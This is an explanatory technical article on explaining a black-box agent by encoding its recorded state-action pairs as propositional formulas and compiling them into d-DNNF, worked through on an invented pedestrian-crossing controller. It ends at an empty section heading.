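# Explaining a Black-Box Agent by Compiling Its Observed Behaviour into d-DNNF

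## What does it mean to explain an agent from a record of what it did?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses what to do next. For example, a traffic-light controller reads its sensors every few seconds and picks which lanes get a green light. Many agents now learn their behaviour by trial and error and store it in a neural network, whose numbers give people no usable explanation of why the agent chose one action over another. Such an agent is called a black box because an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other.

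In 2020 Christian Muise and colleagues proposed a way to explain a black-box agent using only a record of the situations it met and the actions it took in them. Their method writes the record as a formula of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), then translates it into a form called deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. With a formula in this form, a computer can very quickly count the recorded situations that meet a given condition. Many questions about an agent can be answered by counting, such as how often the cars in the record went when a pedestrian was waiting.

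Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the agent at each step receives a state (a set of facts about its situation), chooses an action, and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Each observation is a state-action pair, made up of the state the agent was in and the action it took, and the record is the set of all these pairs.

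Explanations of agents differ in scope. A local explanation, in Saulières's terms, accounts for one choice of action, while a global one describes the policy as a whole. A person questioning an agent often wants something in between, an answer about a group of situations:

- What does the agent do when Y holds?
- When does the agent do X?
- What is the world like when the agent does X?

The second and third questions look alike but need different answers. The answer to the "when" question is a condition that picks out the states in which the agent does X. The answer to the "what is the world like" question is a profile of those states, such as how often a car is waiting and how often it is raining.

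All of this explains the agent's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. We can learn from a record that a controller favours pedestrians in the rain, but not whether the designers intended that or it arose by chance in training.

### What the method assumes

The method in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues, 2020) requires discrete states and actions. In practice, each fact about a state becomes a yes-or-no variable, so a controller with n such variables has 2ⁿ possible states. A continuous reading, such as the distance to the nearest car, must first be converted into a variable like "car within 20 metres". The choice of cut-off affects every later answer, and Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues leave the question of how to choose good cut-offs to future work.

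The policy must also be deterministic, meaning that the same state always gets the same action, although nobody needs to know the rule. This requirement applies to the state as the record describes it. Suppose a crossing controller also followed a clock, and the record left the clock out. The same recorded state could then appear once with cars going and once with people walking. These two state-action pairs would conflict even though the controller never acted at random.

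The method assumes nothing about the environment and does not need the probability that one state follows another. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues contrast this with imitation learning, which trains a new policy to copy the agent and, by their account, must also learn how the environment behaves. The simplest kind of imitation learning, which only fits a predictor to the pairs, does not need to learn this. The method needs only pairs, so it would work equally well on a record of human decisions. However, the pairs are unordered, so one cannot use the record to work out how long the pedestrian will wait if the cars go now.

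### A crossing controller

In this invented example, a controller runs a pedestrian crossing. It observes whether a car is waiting (c), whether a pedestrian is waiting (p) and whether it is raining (r). It has two actions, letting cars go (G) or letting people walk (W). Someone watches it for a while and records what it does, writing 1 for true and 0 for false.

| c (car waiting) | p (pedestrian waiting) | r (rain) | Action |
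|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | G |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | G |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | G |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | W |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | W |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | W |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never seen |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | never seen |

The six recorded states, written in the order c, p, r, are 100, 101, 110, 111, 010 and 011. Every count for the crossing from here on is calculated by hand from this table, not taken from a source.

In the three rainy states on record, the controller lets cars go in 101 and people walk in 111 and 011. Cars go whenever a car is waiting, unless a pedestrian is also waiting and it is raining. Of the three states in which cars go, all have a car waiting, one has a pedestrian waiting, and one has rain. Rain changes the outcome only when a car and a pedestrian are both waiting, in which case the car goes if it is dry and the pedestrian walks if it is raining.

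These answers cover six states. An empty crossing, wet or dry, was never observed, so any claim about what the controller does there is a guess. A method that reports percentages needs a rule for handling the two missing rows.

A person can work through a record of three variables without a computer, but thirty variables have more than a billion possible states, and even a modest record of them is too long to read.

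### Formulas, models and d-DNNF

A Boolean variable, such as c, p or r, is either true or false. A formula combines variables with ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). A model of a formula assigns true or false to every variable in a way that makes the formula true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to machine-learning models. The formula c ∧ ¬p, over the variables c and p alone, has one model, in which c is true and p is false. The formula c ∨ p, over all three of the crossing's state variables, has six models, which are exactly the six recorded states.

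Many different formulas can have the same set of models, and a formula's form determines what a computer can do with it efficiently. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) defines more than a dozen forms. The table below restates the definitions that matter here, with examples in the crossing's variables.

| Form or property | Definition | An example | A formula that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
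| Negation normal form (NNF) | ¬ stands only directly on variables | ¬c ∨ ¬p | ¬(c ∧ p) |
| Conjunctive normal form (CNF) | an AND of ORs | (c ∨ p) ∧ (¬c ∨ r) | (c ∧ ¬p) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| Disjunctive normal form (DNF) | an OR of ANDs | (c ∧ ¬p) ∨ (p ∧ r) | (c ∨ p) ∧ (¬c ∨ r) |
| Decomposable | the branches under any AND share no variable | (c ∨ p) ∧ r | (c ∨ p) ∧ (¬c ∨ r), which has c on both sides |
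| Deterministic | no two branches under any OR can be true together | (c ∧ p) ∨ (¬c ∧ r) | (c ∧ p) ∨ r, where both branches hold if c, p and r are all true |
| d-DNNF | an NNF that is decomposable and deterministic | p ∧ (¬c ∨ (c ∧ r)) | p ∧ (¬c ∨ r), where both branches of the OR hold if c is false and r is true |

"Deterministic" has two unrelated meanings here. A policy is deterministic if it gives each state one action, and a formula is deterministic if no two branches of an OR can be true at once.

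Both properties are there to make models easy to count. The d-DNNF example in the last row, p ∧ (¬c ∨ (c ∧ r)), is true in exactly the recorded states where people walk. In the OR, the branch ¬c leaves r free, so it covers two combinations of c and r, and the branch c ∧ r covers one. The branches exclude each other, so their counts add to 2 + 1 = 3. The variable p must be true, which multiplies the total by one. The formula therefore has three models, which matches the table of observations.

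The formula p ∧ (¬c ∨ r) has the same three models, but the same procedure counts four. The branches ¬c and r each cover two combinations, and a rainy crossing with no car is counted twice because it falls under both. Without decomposability the error can be larger. In (c ∨ p) ∧ (¬c ∨ r), each side has three models over its own two variables, and multiplying gives nine, although three variables allow only eight assignments. The correct count is four. Multiplying fails here because the two sides share c, so their models can't be chosen independently.

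A further property, smoothness, mostly helps keep track of variables when counting. A formula is smooth if the branches under any OR mention the same variables. In the example above, the branch ¬c does not mention r, so the count came out right only because both possible values of r were counted for that branch. Darwiche and Marquis prove that any d-DNNF can be made smooth in polynomial time without losing the other two properties.

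An NNF formula can be drawn as a graph, with variables and negated variables at the bottom and ANDs and ORs above them, leading up to a single root. Two nodes can point to the same node below, so a d-DNNF saves space by including a subformula only once even when it is used in several places.

### Paying once, then asking

Translating an arbitrary formula into d-DNNF can be slow. Knowledge compilation is the idea that the translation is often worthwhile because it happens once, offline, and makes each later query quick. Darwiche and Marquis describe the aim as moving as much of the work as possible into the offline phase, where the time it takes is spread over all the later queries. They judge a target form by how compact it is and by which queries and changes it supports in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's size).

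Two operations matter most for questions about an agent. Model counting finds how many assignments of its variables satisfy a formula, and conditioning fixes some variables to true or false and simplifies what remains. A d-DNNF allows both in polynomial time. CNF and DNF allow conditioning in polynomial time, but not counting, unless P = NP.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*, give a small example of what compilation does. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the crossing, it starts from this CNF:

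(w ∨ x) ∧ (¬w ∨ ¬x) ∧ (y ∨ z ∨ w) ∧ (y ∨ z ∨ x)

The number of models is hard to see, since every clause shares variables with the others. An equivalent d-DNNF is:

((¬w ∧ x) ∨ (w ∧ ¬x)) ∧ (y ∨ (¬y ∧ z))

Exactly one of w and x is true, which can happen in two ways, and at least one of y and z is true, which can happen in three ways. There are therefore 2 × 3 = 6 models.

Offline compilation is still the bottleneck. Xu and colleagues report that compiling large real-world formulas often takes more time and memory than a single machine has, and they built their system to spread the work over many machines. They also cite the carmaker Renault as a case where compilation is worth the effort, because compiling its product options in advance lets its configuration tool respond quickly as someone customises a car. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) takes the same approach to automated planning,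 where a single, computationally demanding compilation into d-DNNF allows fast counts of plans under whatever conditions the user sets.

Compilation saves time only if there are enough questions. If compiling takes an hour and direct counting would take a minute per question, the two approaches take the same total time at about sixty questions (ignoring the short time each query takes on the compiled form). Explanation is a natural use for compilation because a person exploring an agent's behaviour tends to ask questions in bursts, each answer prompting the next, and will not wait a minute each time.

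A record like the crossing's, however, is an unusually easy kind of DNF. Each row fixes every variable, so each row is one model, and once the duplicates are removed anyone can count models by counting rows. Darwiche and Marquis treat such lists as a form of their own and rank it among the most tractable they study. Since the list already makes counting easy, the case for compiling an agent's record rests on size, because a d-DNNF is never much larger than the list and can be far smaller, and on formulas that also cover states outside the record.

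### From record to answer

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues convert the record to a DNF, then to a CNF, and then to a d-DNNF that can be queried. Each state-action pair becomes an AND of facts, with the actions included as variables. The crossing's first row, for instance, becomes c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ G ∧ ¬W. An OR over all the rows gives the DNF. The next step rewrites this as a CNF, partly because ready-made compilers such as c2d, DSHARP and D4 take CNF as input, and partly because the step allows different ways of encoding the record. One of these compilers then produces the d-DNNF, which completes the offline work. To answer a question, the software conditions the d-DNNF on whatever the user has specified, counts the remaining models, and reports shares of that count as percentages.

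Darwiche introduced d-DNNF in *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* for purposes quite different from explaining agents, among them belief revision, where a program has to keep its beliefs consistent as new facts arrive. The questions used here come from human-robot interaction. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that lets robots describe their own policies and answer people's queries about them. Later work on explaining agents adopted its questions, including "Why did the agent not do X in this state?", which counting does not directly address.

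Two years later, Booth, Muise and Shah's *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019) tested how well people understand logical statements written in different forms. The same three researchers, with Wollenstein-Betech and Yasaman Khazaeni of IBM, then combined this earlier work in *Modeling Blackbox Agent Behaviour via Knowledge Compilation*. They presented it at a workshop on plan, activity and intent recognition, which EasyChair's *PAIR-AAAI-2020* page places in New York in February 2020. The workshop covered inference about software agents, robots or people from observations of their behaviour. Also in 2020, Wollenstein-Betech, Muise, Khazaeni and two colleagues at Boston University applied the method to a simulated traffic light whose controller had learned its policy with a deep neural network.

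## How is the record turned into a logical formula?

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues mention encoding the record in "various flavors" of CNF, but refer readers to the 2020 workshop paper by Muise and colleagues for the details. That paper does not seem to be publicly available, and MIT's *Publications* page lists only its title and authors. The encodings below therefore use standard techniques in logic and may differ from those Muise and colleagues used.

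The choice of encoding can change the answers. Two reasonable encodings of the crossing's record give likelihoods of 100% and 67% that people walk when no car is waiting.

### State variables

The crossing's three facts are already yes-or-no, so each becomes one Boolean variable. Numbers take more work. Suppose the controller measures the distance to the nearest car and we sort the readings into three bands. There are three common ways to write the bands as Boolean variables:

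| Distance to nearest car | One variable per band (near, middle, far) | Thresholds (within 10 m, within 20 m) | Binary code (two bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 m | 1 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| 10 to 20 m | 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| over 20 m | 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 1 0 |

One-hot encoding uses one variable per band, which makes it easy to ask about a single band. Thresholds suit questions like "is a car within 20 metres?", because the user fixes only one variable. A binary code needs the fewest variables when there are many bands (seven bits are enough for 100), but people can't interpret a single bit on its own, so the software has to translate every question.

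Encoding a finite list of values as Boolean variables loses no information. Kübler, Zengler and Küchlin (2010) make this point about the options in a product range in *Model Counting in Product Configuration*, where they count the valid configurations of Mercedes-Benz cars. However, all three encodings allow some patterns that can't occur, such as a nearest car that is both near and far. If the one-hot distance replaces the variable c, the crossing has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states, but its five state variables have 32 patterns. Extra clauses have to rule out the other 20. Otherwise, a formula that allows any action in unrecorded states will count those 20 patterns as real situations.

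Sorting the readings into bands does lose information. Suppose a controller lets people walk when the nearest car is more than 15 metres away, but the record only shows whether a car is within 20 metres. Cars at 12 and 18 metres then give the same recorded state with different actions, so the record looks contradictory even though the controller follows a fixed rule. Finer bands reduce this risk but increase the number of possible states. With ten bands the crossing has 40, and the same number of observations leaves more of them unseen.

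Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with their traffic-light controller. They divided each approach to the junction into cells and recorded only whether each cell contained a vehicle. Longer cells give less precise vehicle positions, while shorter ones add variables and lengthen the controller's training. The controller received only these yes-or-no facts, so the record contained all of its input. A record made this way for an agent that uses a camera or a continuous sensor may omit some of the agent's input.

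*Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020) outlines a way to choose variables automatically, selecting them from a large pool of candidate features while fitting decision trees to a black-box agent's behaviour. A cruder check is to count, for each candidate cut-off, how many recorded states end up with two different actions. This can't be the only criterion because it favours ever finer bands, which leave more states observed only once and so unable to conflict with anything.

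### Action variables

In a small example about starting a car, Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues use one variable for each of three actions: driving, switching to drive mode and inserting the key. An encoding of this kind has to ensure that exactly one action is true. For the crossing, this takes two clauses:

(G ∨ W) ∧ (¬G ∨ ¬W)

With k actions, one clause requires that at least one occurs, and one clause for each pair prevents both from occurring together, for a total of 1 + k(k − 1)/2 clauses. Four traffic-light phases need 7 clauses, and 100 actions need 4,951. Kübler and colleagues use the same kind of constraint for a toy car that must have exactly one of three engines.

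A binary code needs fewer variables than one variable per action. The crossing could use W alone, where ¬W means that cars go. Four actions fit into two bits with no further constraint. Three actions in two bits leave a spare code, which the formula has to rule out, or counts will include a fourth action that doesn't exist. A binary code also makes the formula harder to read. One variable per action seems the better default for explanation, since people mostly ask about one action at a time.

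Leaving out the actions that the agent did not take is an easy mistake. If the crossing's first row were c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ G, without ¬W, then W could be true or false and the row would have two models. Six such rows would have twelve models, four of them with no car waiting. W is true in all four and G in two, so for that case the software would report a 100% likelihood that people walk and a 50% likelihood that cars go.

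The "exactly one" constraint is wrong for agents that take several actions at once. For example, a controller may be allowed to turn at most five of twenty signals green. A CNF without extra variables needs one clause for every set of six signals, or 38,760 clauses. *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (Sundermann, Vill and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for configurable products by writing such limits as inequalities over 0-1 variables and compiling them directly into d-DNNF. The limit on signals would take a single inequality. In the paper's tests, the CNF method could only handle limits on groups of up to 15 features, while direct compilation handled groups of thousands.

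### States that nobody observed

The crossing's record has no rows for an empty crossing. We can either exclude those states from the formula or include them without specifying the agent's action.

The observed-only encoding is an OR of full rows, each fixing every state variable and every action variable, so it excludes states that aren't in the record. The open encoding turns each row into a rule that says "in this state, take this action". For example, the rule "if c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬r then G" is equivalent to the clause ¬c ∨ p ∨ r ∨ G, which is false only when the state matches the rule's condition and the action isn't G.

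| State (c, p, r) | Row in the observed-only encoding | Clause in the open encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ G ∧ ¬W | ¬c ∨ p ∨ r ∨ G |
| 101 | c ∧ ¬p ∧ r ∧ G ∧ ¬W | ¬c ∨ p ∨ ¬r ∨ G |
| 110 | c ∧ p ∧ ¬r ∧ G ∧ ¬W | ¬c ∨ ¬p ∨ r ∨ G |
| 111 | c ∧ p ∧ r ∧ ¬G ∧ W | ¬c ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ W |
| 010 | ¬c ∧ p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬G ∧ W | c ∨ ¬p ∨ r ∨ W |
| 011 | ¬c ∧ p ∧ r ∧ ¬G ∧ W | c ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ W |

The observed-only encoding is an OR of its rows, while the open encoding is an AND of its clauses and the two clauses that require exactly one action.

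The observed-only formula has six models, one per row. The open formula has ten, one for each of the six recorded states and two for each of the two unseen states, where either action is allowed. In general, if there are m distinct recorded states, n Boolean state variables and k actions, and no state was recorded with two different actions, the observed-only formula has m models and the open formula has m + k(2ⁿ − m). If only N of the 2ⁿ patterns are possible, as with the distance bands, N replaces 2ⁿ.

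| Likelihood at the crossing | Observed-only | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go, given that a car is waiting | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| People walk, given that no car is waiting | 2/2 = 100% | 4/6 ≈ 67% |

The encodings agree when a car is waiting, because all four of those states are on record, but they disagree when no car is waiting. The 100% figure covers only the two recorded states, and a user could easily take it as a claim about the empty crossing too. The 67% figure mixes two states in which people certainly walk with two in which the formula allows either action, so it isn't an estimate of what the controller would do.

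As the number of variables grows, unseen states quickly outnumber recorded ones. With 30 variables, two actions and 10,000 distinct recorded states, the open formula has 2,147,473,648 models, and only about one in 215,000 of them comes from the record. Almost any broad question about an action will get an answer very close to 50%, whatever the agent does. The open encoding makes sense when the record covers most possible states, or when the question is narrow enough to involve only recorded states. For a sparse record, the observed-only encoding seems the safer choice, as long as users know that its percentages cover only recorded states.

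We could also assign an artificial action, "unknown", to every unseen state. The crossing would then have eight models, one per state. With no car waiting, the likelihood would be 50% that people walk and 50% that the action is unknown. This keeps the gaps visible, but in the 30-variable example the answer to nearly every broad question would be "unknown".

### One state with two actions

Suppose the observer returns to the crossing and sees cars go when a car and a pedestrian are waiting in the rain. In the earlier record, people walk in that state (111), so the state now has two actions. The cause could be a discarded variable, a coarse cut-off or a controller that really acts at random.

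The observed-only encoding keeps both rows and now has seven models. In state 111, each action has a likelihood of 1/2. Across all rainy states with a pedestrian waiting, people walk in two out of three models.

In the open encoding, by contrast, one clause requires W in state 111, another requires G, and the formula allows only one action at a time. No assignment can meet all three requirements, so state 111 has no models, and the total falls from ten to nine. A question about that state alone gives 0/0, but a broader question gives a normal-looking answer that is misleading. For rainy states with a pedestrian waiting, only 011 is left, so the likelihood that people walk is 1/1, or 100%. It was also 100% before the new observation, so seeing cars go in the rain did not change the answer.

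Conflicting actions for the same recorded state need not make any step of the pipeline fail, because the formula still has models and the compiler can process it as usual. If j of the m recorded states have such conflicts, the open formula has (m − j) + k(2ⁿ − m) models. Grouping the record by state before writing any clauses is therefore worthwhile, since it exposes every conflict with little work.

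If the record contains conflicts, one option is to keep only the most common action for each state, which discards the exceptions. Another is to write a clause that allows every action seen in the state, such as ¬c ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ G ∨ W. With only two actions, however, that clause adds nothing to the requirement G ∨ W, so a state with a known conflict is encoded the same way as an unobserved one. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues leave policies that vary their actions to future work. They expect to need weighted model counting, in which some models count for more than others.

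### From rows to clauses

The open encoding is already a CNF, with eight clauses for the crossing. The observed-only encoding is a DNF and needs to be converted to CNF before compiling. An OR of distinct full rows is already a d-DNNF, so the only reason to convert it is to let a compiler look for a smaller d-DNNF.

The textbook conversion distributes OR over AND. For example, (w ∧ x) ∨ (y ∧ z) becomes (w ∨ y) ∧ (w ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z). The result has one clause for every way of choosing one item from each row. The crossing has six rows of five items, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 clauses before any simplification. A record with 100 rows of 32 items (30 state variables and two actions) gives 32¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰ clauses.

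The Tseitin transformation avoids this growth by adding a helper variable for each row and defining it to be true exactly when the row is true. For the first row of the crossing, the definition is:

t₁ ⇔ (c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ G ∧ ¬W)

Written as clauses, this becomes:

(¬t₁ ∨ c) ∧ (¬t₁ ∨ ¬p) ∧ (¬t₁ ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬t₁ ∨ G) ∧ (¬t₁ ∨ ¬W) ∧ (t₁ ∨ ¬c ∨ p ∨ r ∨ ¬G ∨ W)

The five short clauses make the row true whenever t₁ is true, and the long clause makes t₁ true whenever the row is. Another clause, t₁ ∨ t₂ ∨ … ∨ t₆, requires at least one row to hold. The crossing therefore needs six extra variables and 6 × 6 + 1 = 37 clauses. In general, a record needs m(n + k + 1) + 1 clauses, so the record with 100 rows needs 3,301.

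The helper variables don't change the model count. Their definitions fix each helper's value once the original variables have values, so every model of the original formula matches exactly one model of the CNF. *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness* (Derkinderen, 2024) explains how to remove the helpers after compilation by replacing each helper and its negation with "true". The result is still a d-DNNF, but it can contain parts that are always true, which a single pass can find and delete.

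Removing the helpers and the leftover pieces cut the size of the d-DNNF by 77.5% on average across Derkinderen's main benchmarks. Three of the test formulas started as DNFs, as an agent's record does, and shrank to between 21% and 50% of their original size. Leftover pieces are rare when the branches of an OR exclude each other, as distinct full rows do, so for an agent's record most of the benefit should come from removing the helpers.

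### When a shorter translation spoils the count

Some converters produce fewer clauses by keeping only one direction of each definition. *On CNF Conversion for SAT and SMT Enumeration* (2023) describes one such translation, which Plaisted and Greenbaum published in 1986. If a subformula appears only positively, as every row in the record's OR does, the converter only has to require that the subformula is true whenever its helper is. For the crossing, this removes the six long clauses and leaves 31.

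The shorter, one-sided version can be used to check whether a formula has any models, but it can give the wrong number of them. Kübler and colleagues show this with a formula of the form x ∨ (y ∧ z), which has five models. The full definitions preserve that count, while the one-sided version gives six. When x, y and z are all true, x alone satisfies the formula, so the helper for y ∧ z can be true or false, and the same assignment is counted twice. *Exploiting d-DNNFs for Repetitive Counting Queries on Feature Models* (2023) warns that conversions that change the number of models can lead to faulty results when analysts count the valid versions of configurable software.

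The one-sided version gives the correct count of six for the crossing as recorded. Its rows are full and distinct, so no two can be true together. At most one helper can therefore be true, and the last clause requires at least one. Duplicate rows would inflate the count. If the same row appears twice, it gets two helpers, and either or both can be true, so one observed state counts three times. A row that appears d times counts 2ᵈ − 1 times, which is 1,023 for ten sightings. A user might mistake this for a sensible weighting by frequency. Removing duplicates first or using the full definitions prevents the error.

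If no state has conflicting actions, we can also write the observed-only formula without helper variables, as the open formula plus clauses that ban every unseen state. At the crossing, both unseen states have no car and no pedestrian, so the single clause c ∨ p bans them. This gives nine clauses and the same six models. For a larger record, we can arrange the recorded states as a tree that branches on one variable at a time, and add a clause for each branch that no recorded state follows. That takes at most m × n clauses, since each recorded state passes n branching points. Only experiments can show whether compilers produce smaller graphs from this version than from the Tseitin version.

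The conversion to CNF also hides structure that a counting program could have used. Kübler and colleagues built a counter that works directly on the original formulas, and it took about 1.3 and 2.2 hours on their two largest car formulas. The compiler c2d, working from the CNF, had finished neither after six hours. On a smaller formula, however, a CNF-based counter was much faster than theirs. These results date from 2010 and don't show how today's compilers would perform on an agent's record.

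### Merging rows before compilation

Some rows of the crossing's record can be combined. States 100 and 101 differ only in the rain and have the same action, so the single row c ∧ ¬p ∧ G ∧ ¬W covers both. States 010 and 011 combine in the same way. This reduces the six rows to four and the Tseitin version from 37 clauses to 23. The models over the original variables stay the same, because every state that the shorter rows cover is in the record.

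Dropping more variables can produce conflicting rules that fit the record equally well. "If no pedestrian is waiting, cars go" and "if no car is waiting, people walk" both fit every row, but they give opposite answers for the empty crossing. The likelihood that people walk when no car is waiting is 2/4, or 50%, under the first rule and 4/4, or 100%, under the second.

An automatic procedure that looks for short rules could easily produce both. In the open encoding, the two rules then require different actions at the empty crossing, so both unseen states lose all their models, and the total drops to six, covering only recorded states. If we write the rules as rows of an OR instead, the formula allows either action in the unseen states and the total rises to ten, so the two encodings have swapped counts.

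Shortened rows can also overlap, which brings back the problem with one-sided definitions. People walk in every recorded state that fits either ¬c ∧ p or p ∧ r. Together these conditions cover the three states in which people walk, but 011 fits both. With one-sided definitions that state counts three times, for a total of five instead of three.

It is safest to merge rows only when the record contains every state the merged row would cover. A decision tree fitted to the record assigns an action to every state, so compiling the tree instead would also give answers about unseen states. The percentages would then describe the tree's predictions, and their accuracy for unseen states would depend on how well the tree predicts the agent's actions there.

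## How does a compiler build the d-DNNF, and what does it cost?

Compilers such as c2d, DSHARP and D4 build a d-DNNF by searching for models with a variant of DPLL, a procedure from the early 1960s for deciding whether a formula has any models. DPLL picks a value for one variable, simplifies the formula, moves on to another variable, and backs up whenever it reaches a contradiction. A compiler does the same, but it continues past the first model until it has covered every possibility, and it keeps its choices as a graph. The DSHARP paper, *Fast d-DNNF Compilation with sharpSAT* by Muise, McIlraith and colleagues, credits Huang and Darwiche with showing in 2005 that the trace of such a search is a d-DNNF.

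### Branching, splitting and reusing

Sundermann and colleagues set out the basic procedure, which takes a CNF and works roughly as follows:

1. If every clause is satisfied, return "true". If the clauses can't all be satisfied, return "false".
2. Divide the remaining clauses into groups that share no variables.
3. In each group, pick a variable v and compile the group twice, once with v true and once with v false.
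4. Join the two results as (v ∧ first result) ∨ (¬v ∧ second result), then join the groups with an AND.

The OR in step 4 is deterministic because one side contains v and the other contains ¬v. The AND is decomposable because the groups share no variables. So the compiler doesn't have to check either property afterwards.

These ORs all have an if-then-else form, which is stricter than d-DNNF requires. *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026) calls the result a decision-DNNF and notes that c2d, DSHARP, D4 and the newer SharpSAT-TD all produce this form. Rewriting it as an ordinary d-DNNF takes linear time, so users can still ask every question a d-DNNF supports, although a less restricted d-DNNF might be smaller.

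Real compilers add two shortcuts. The first is unit propagation: when a clause has only one literal (a variable or its negation) left, the compiler immediately sets that literal to true. The second is caching: when the compiler meets a group of clauses it has already compiled, it links to the existing part of the graph.

The four-variable CNF from the first section shows why caching helps:

(w ∨ x) ∧ (¬w ∨ ¬x) ∧ (y ∨ z ∨ w) ∧ (y ∨ z ∨ x)

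Suppose the compiler branches on w. If w is true, x must be false, and if w is false, x must be true. In both cases, the only clause left is y ∨ z. The compiler builds y ∨ (¬y ∧ z) once, and both branches point to it. In a large formula, thousands of branches may leave the same clauses.

### The crossing, step by step

For the crossing, we can use the nine-clause version of the observed-only encoding (the open encoding plus c ∨ p). The compiler branches on c, then p, then r.

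- **Car, no pedestrian.** The clauses left are r ∨ G, ¬r ∨ G and the two that require exactly one action. If G were false, the first clause would need rain and the second would need no rain. G must therefore be true and W false, and r can take either value.
- **Car and pedestrian.** The clauses r ∨ G and ¬r ∨ W are left, along with the two action clauses. The compiler branches on r. Rain forces W, and dry weather forces G.
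- **No car.** The clause c ∨ p forces p to be true. The clauses r ∨ W and ¬r ∨ W then force W, and r is free again.

When r is free, no clause is down to one literal, so unit propagation alone would not determine the action without branching on r. DSHARP can do this by lookahead, which tries both values of selected variables and, if one leads to a contradiction, fixes the other. A compiler without lookahead would branch on r and reach the same action twice, which is correct but takes more space.

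The resulting graph is:

```
OR
├─ AND: c
│   └─ OR
│       ├─ AND: ¬p, G, ¬W              (r free)
│       └─ AND: p
│           └─ OR
│               ├─ AND: r, W, ¬G
│               └─ AND: ¬r, G, ¬W
└─ AND: ¬c, p, W, ¬G                   (r free)
```

The d-DNNF has the same six models as the record. Its size, usually measured by the number of edges, is 23, compared with 36 for the six full rows drawn as an OR of ANDs. These edge counts and the size bounds for records below are hand calculations, not published figures. The empty crossing has no branch in this graph, but in the open encoding it would have one, leading to an OR that allows either action.

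The crossing is too small for its clauses to split into separate groups, so suppose the controller also turns on a lamp (L) exactly when it is dark (d). The lamp's rule takes two clauses, ¬d ∨ L and d ∨ ¬L, which share no variables with the crossing's clauses. The compiler builds a separate graph for each group of clauses and joins the two graphs with an AND, which adds 8 edges. If the record covers every combination, adding the lamp doubles it from 6 rows to 12. With ten such lamps, each with its own light sensor, the record would have 6,144 rows, while a d-DNNF with 94 edges would represent it exactly.

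This saving depends on two conditions. First, the compiler can find the split immediately only if someone has written the lamp's rule as short clauses. If every clause came from a full row, each would mention every state variable. Second, the record must contain every combination. If some are missing, the observed-only formula has to exclude them, and those exclusions link the lamps to the crossing.

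### What makes compilation expensive

In the worst case, each extra variable doubles the number of branches. The actual number depends on the order in which the compiler picks variables and on how often it can split the formula or reuse earlier work.

The order in which the compiler branches on variables matters a little even in the crossing example. Branching on r first, then c, then p, gives 31 edges instead of 23, or 27 if the compiler detects that two branches are identical. Darwiche and Marquis give a more extreme example using ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which branch on variables in the same order along every path. Their formula is true when x₁ equals y₁, x₂ equals y₂, and so on for n pairs. The diagram stays small if each x is followed immediately by its y, but if all the x variables come first, it has to distinguish 2ⁿ combinations of their values before it reaches the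 first y. For 20 pairs, that is more than a million combinations.

A d-DNNF compiler avoids this problem because the pairs share no variables, so it can separate them before branching. The graph for 20 pairs then has 140 edges, whatever the order. D4 looks for such splits by using a graph-partitioning program to find variables that, once fixed, leave the rest of the formula in disconnected parts. It favours those variables when branching.

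Treewidth measures how well a formula can be split up in this way. It is based on a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause, and it measures how far this graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and n points that are all joined to each other have treewidth n − 1. Amarilli, Capelli and Monet (2018) prove in *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* that a circuit of treewidth k converts to a d-DNNF in time at most 2^O(k) times the circuit's size, which is linear in the size and exponential only in k. A very long formula can therefore be easy to compile if its treewidth is low.

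For some formulas this is close to the best possible result. Amarilli and colleagues show that when a CNF has no negation, and both the length of its clauses and the number of times each variable appears stay below a constant, any d-DNNF for it is exponentially large in the treewidth. A better variable order therefore can't keep the d-DNNF small if the treewidth is high. Other measures of structure give weaker guarantees. For modular pathwidth, which treats points with identical connections as one, *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016) proves that some formulas of size n and width k need graphs of size n^Ω(k). The width then appears in the exponent of n, which is much worse for long formulas.

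The treewidth bound is of little use for an agent's record. Every rule in the open encoding mentions every state variable, so all n are joined to each other and the treewidth is at least n − 1. With 30 state variables, the bound allows a factor on the order of 2³⁰, which is no better than listing every possible state.

### Formulas with no small d-DNNF

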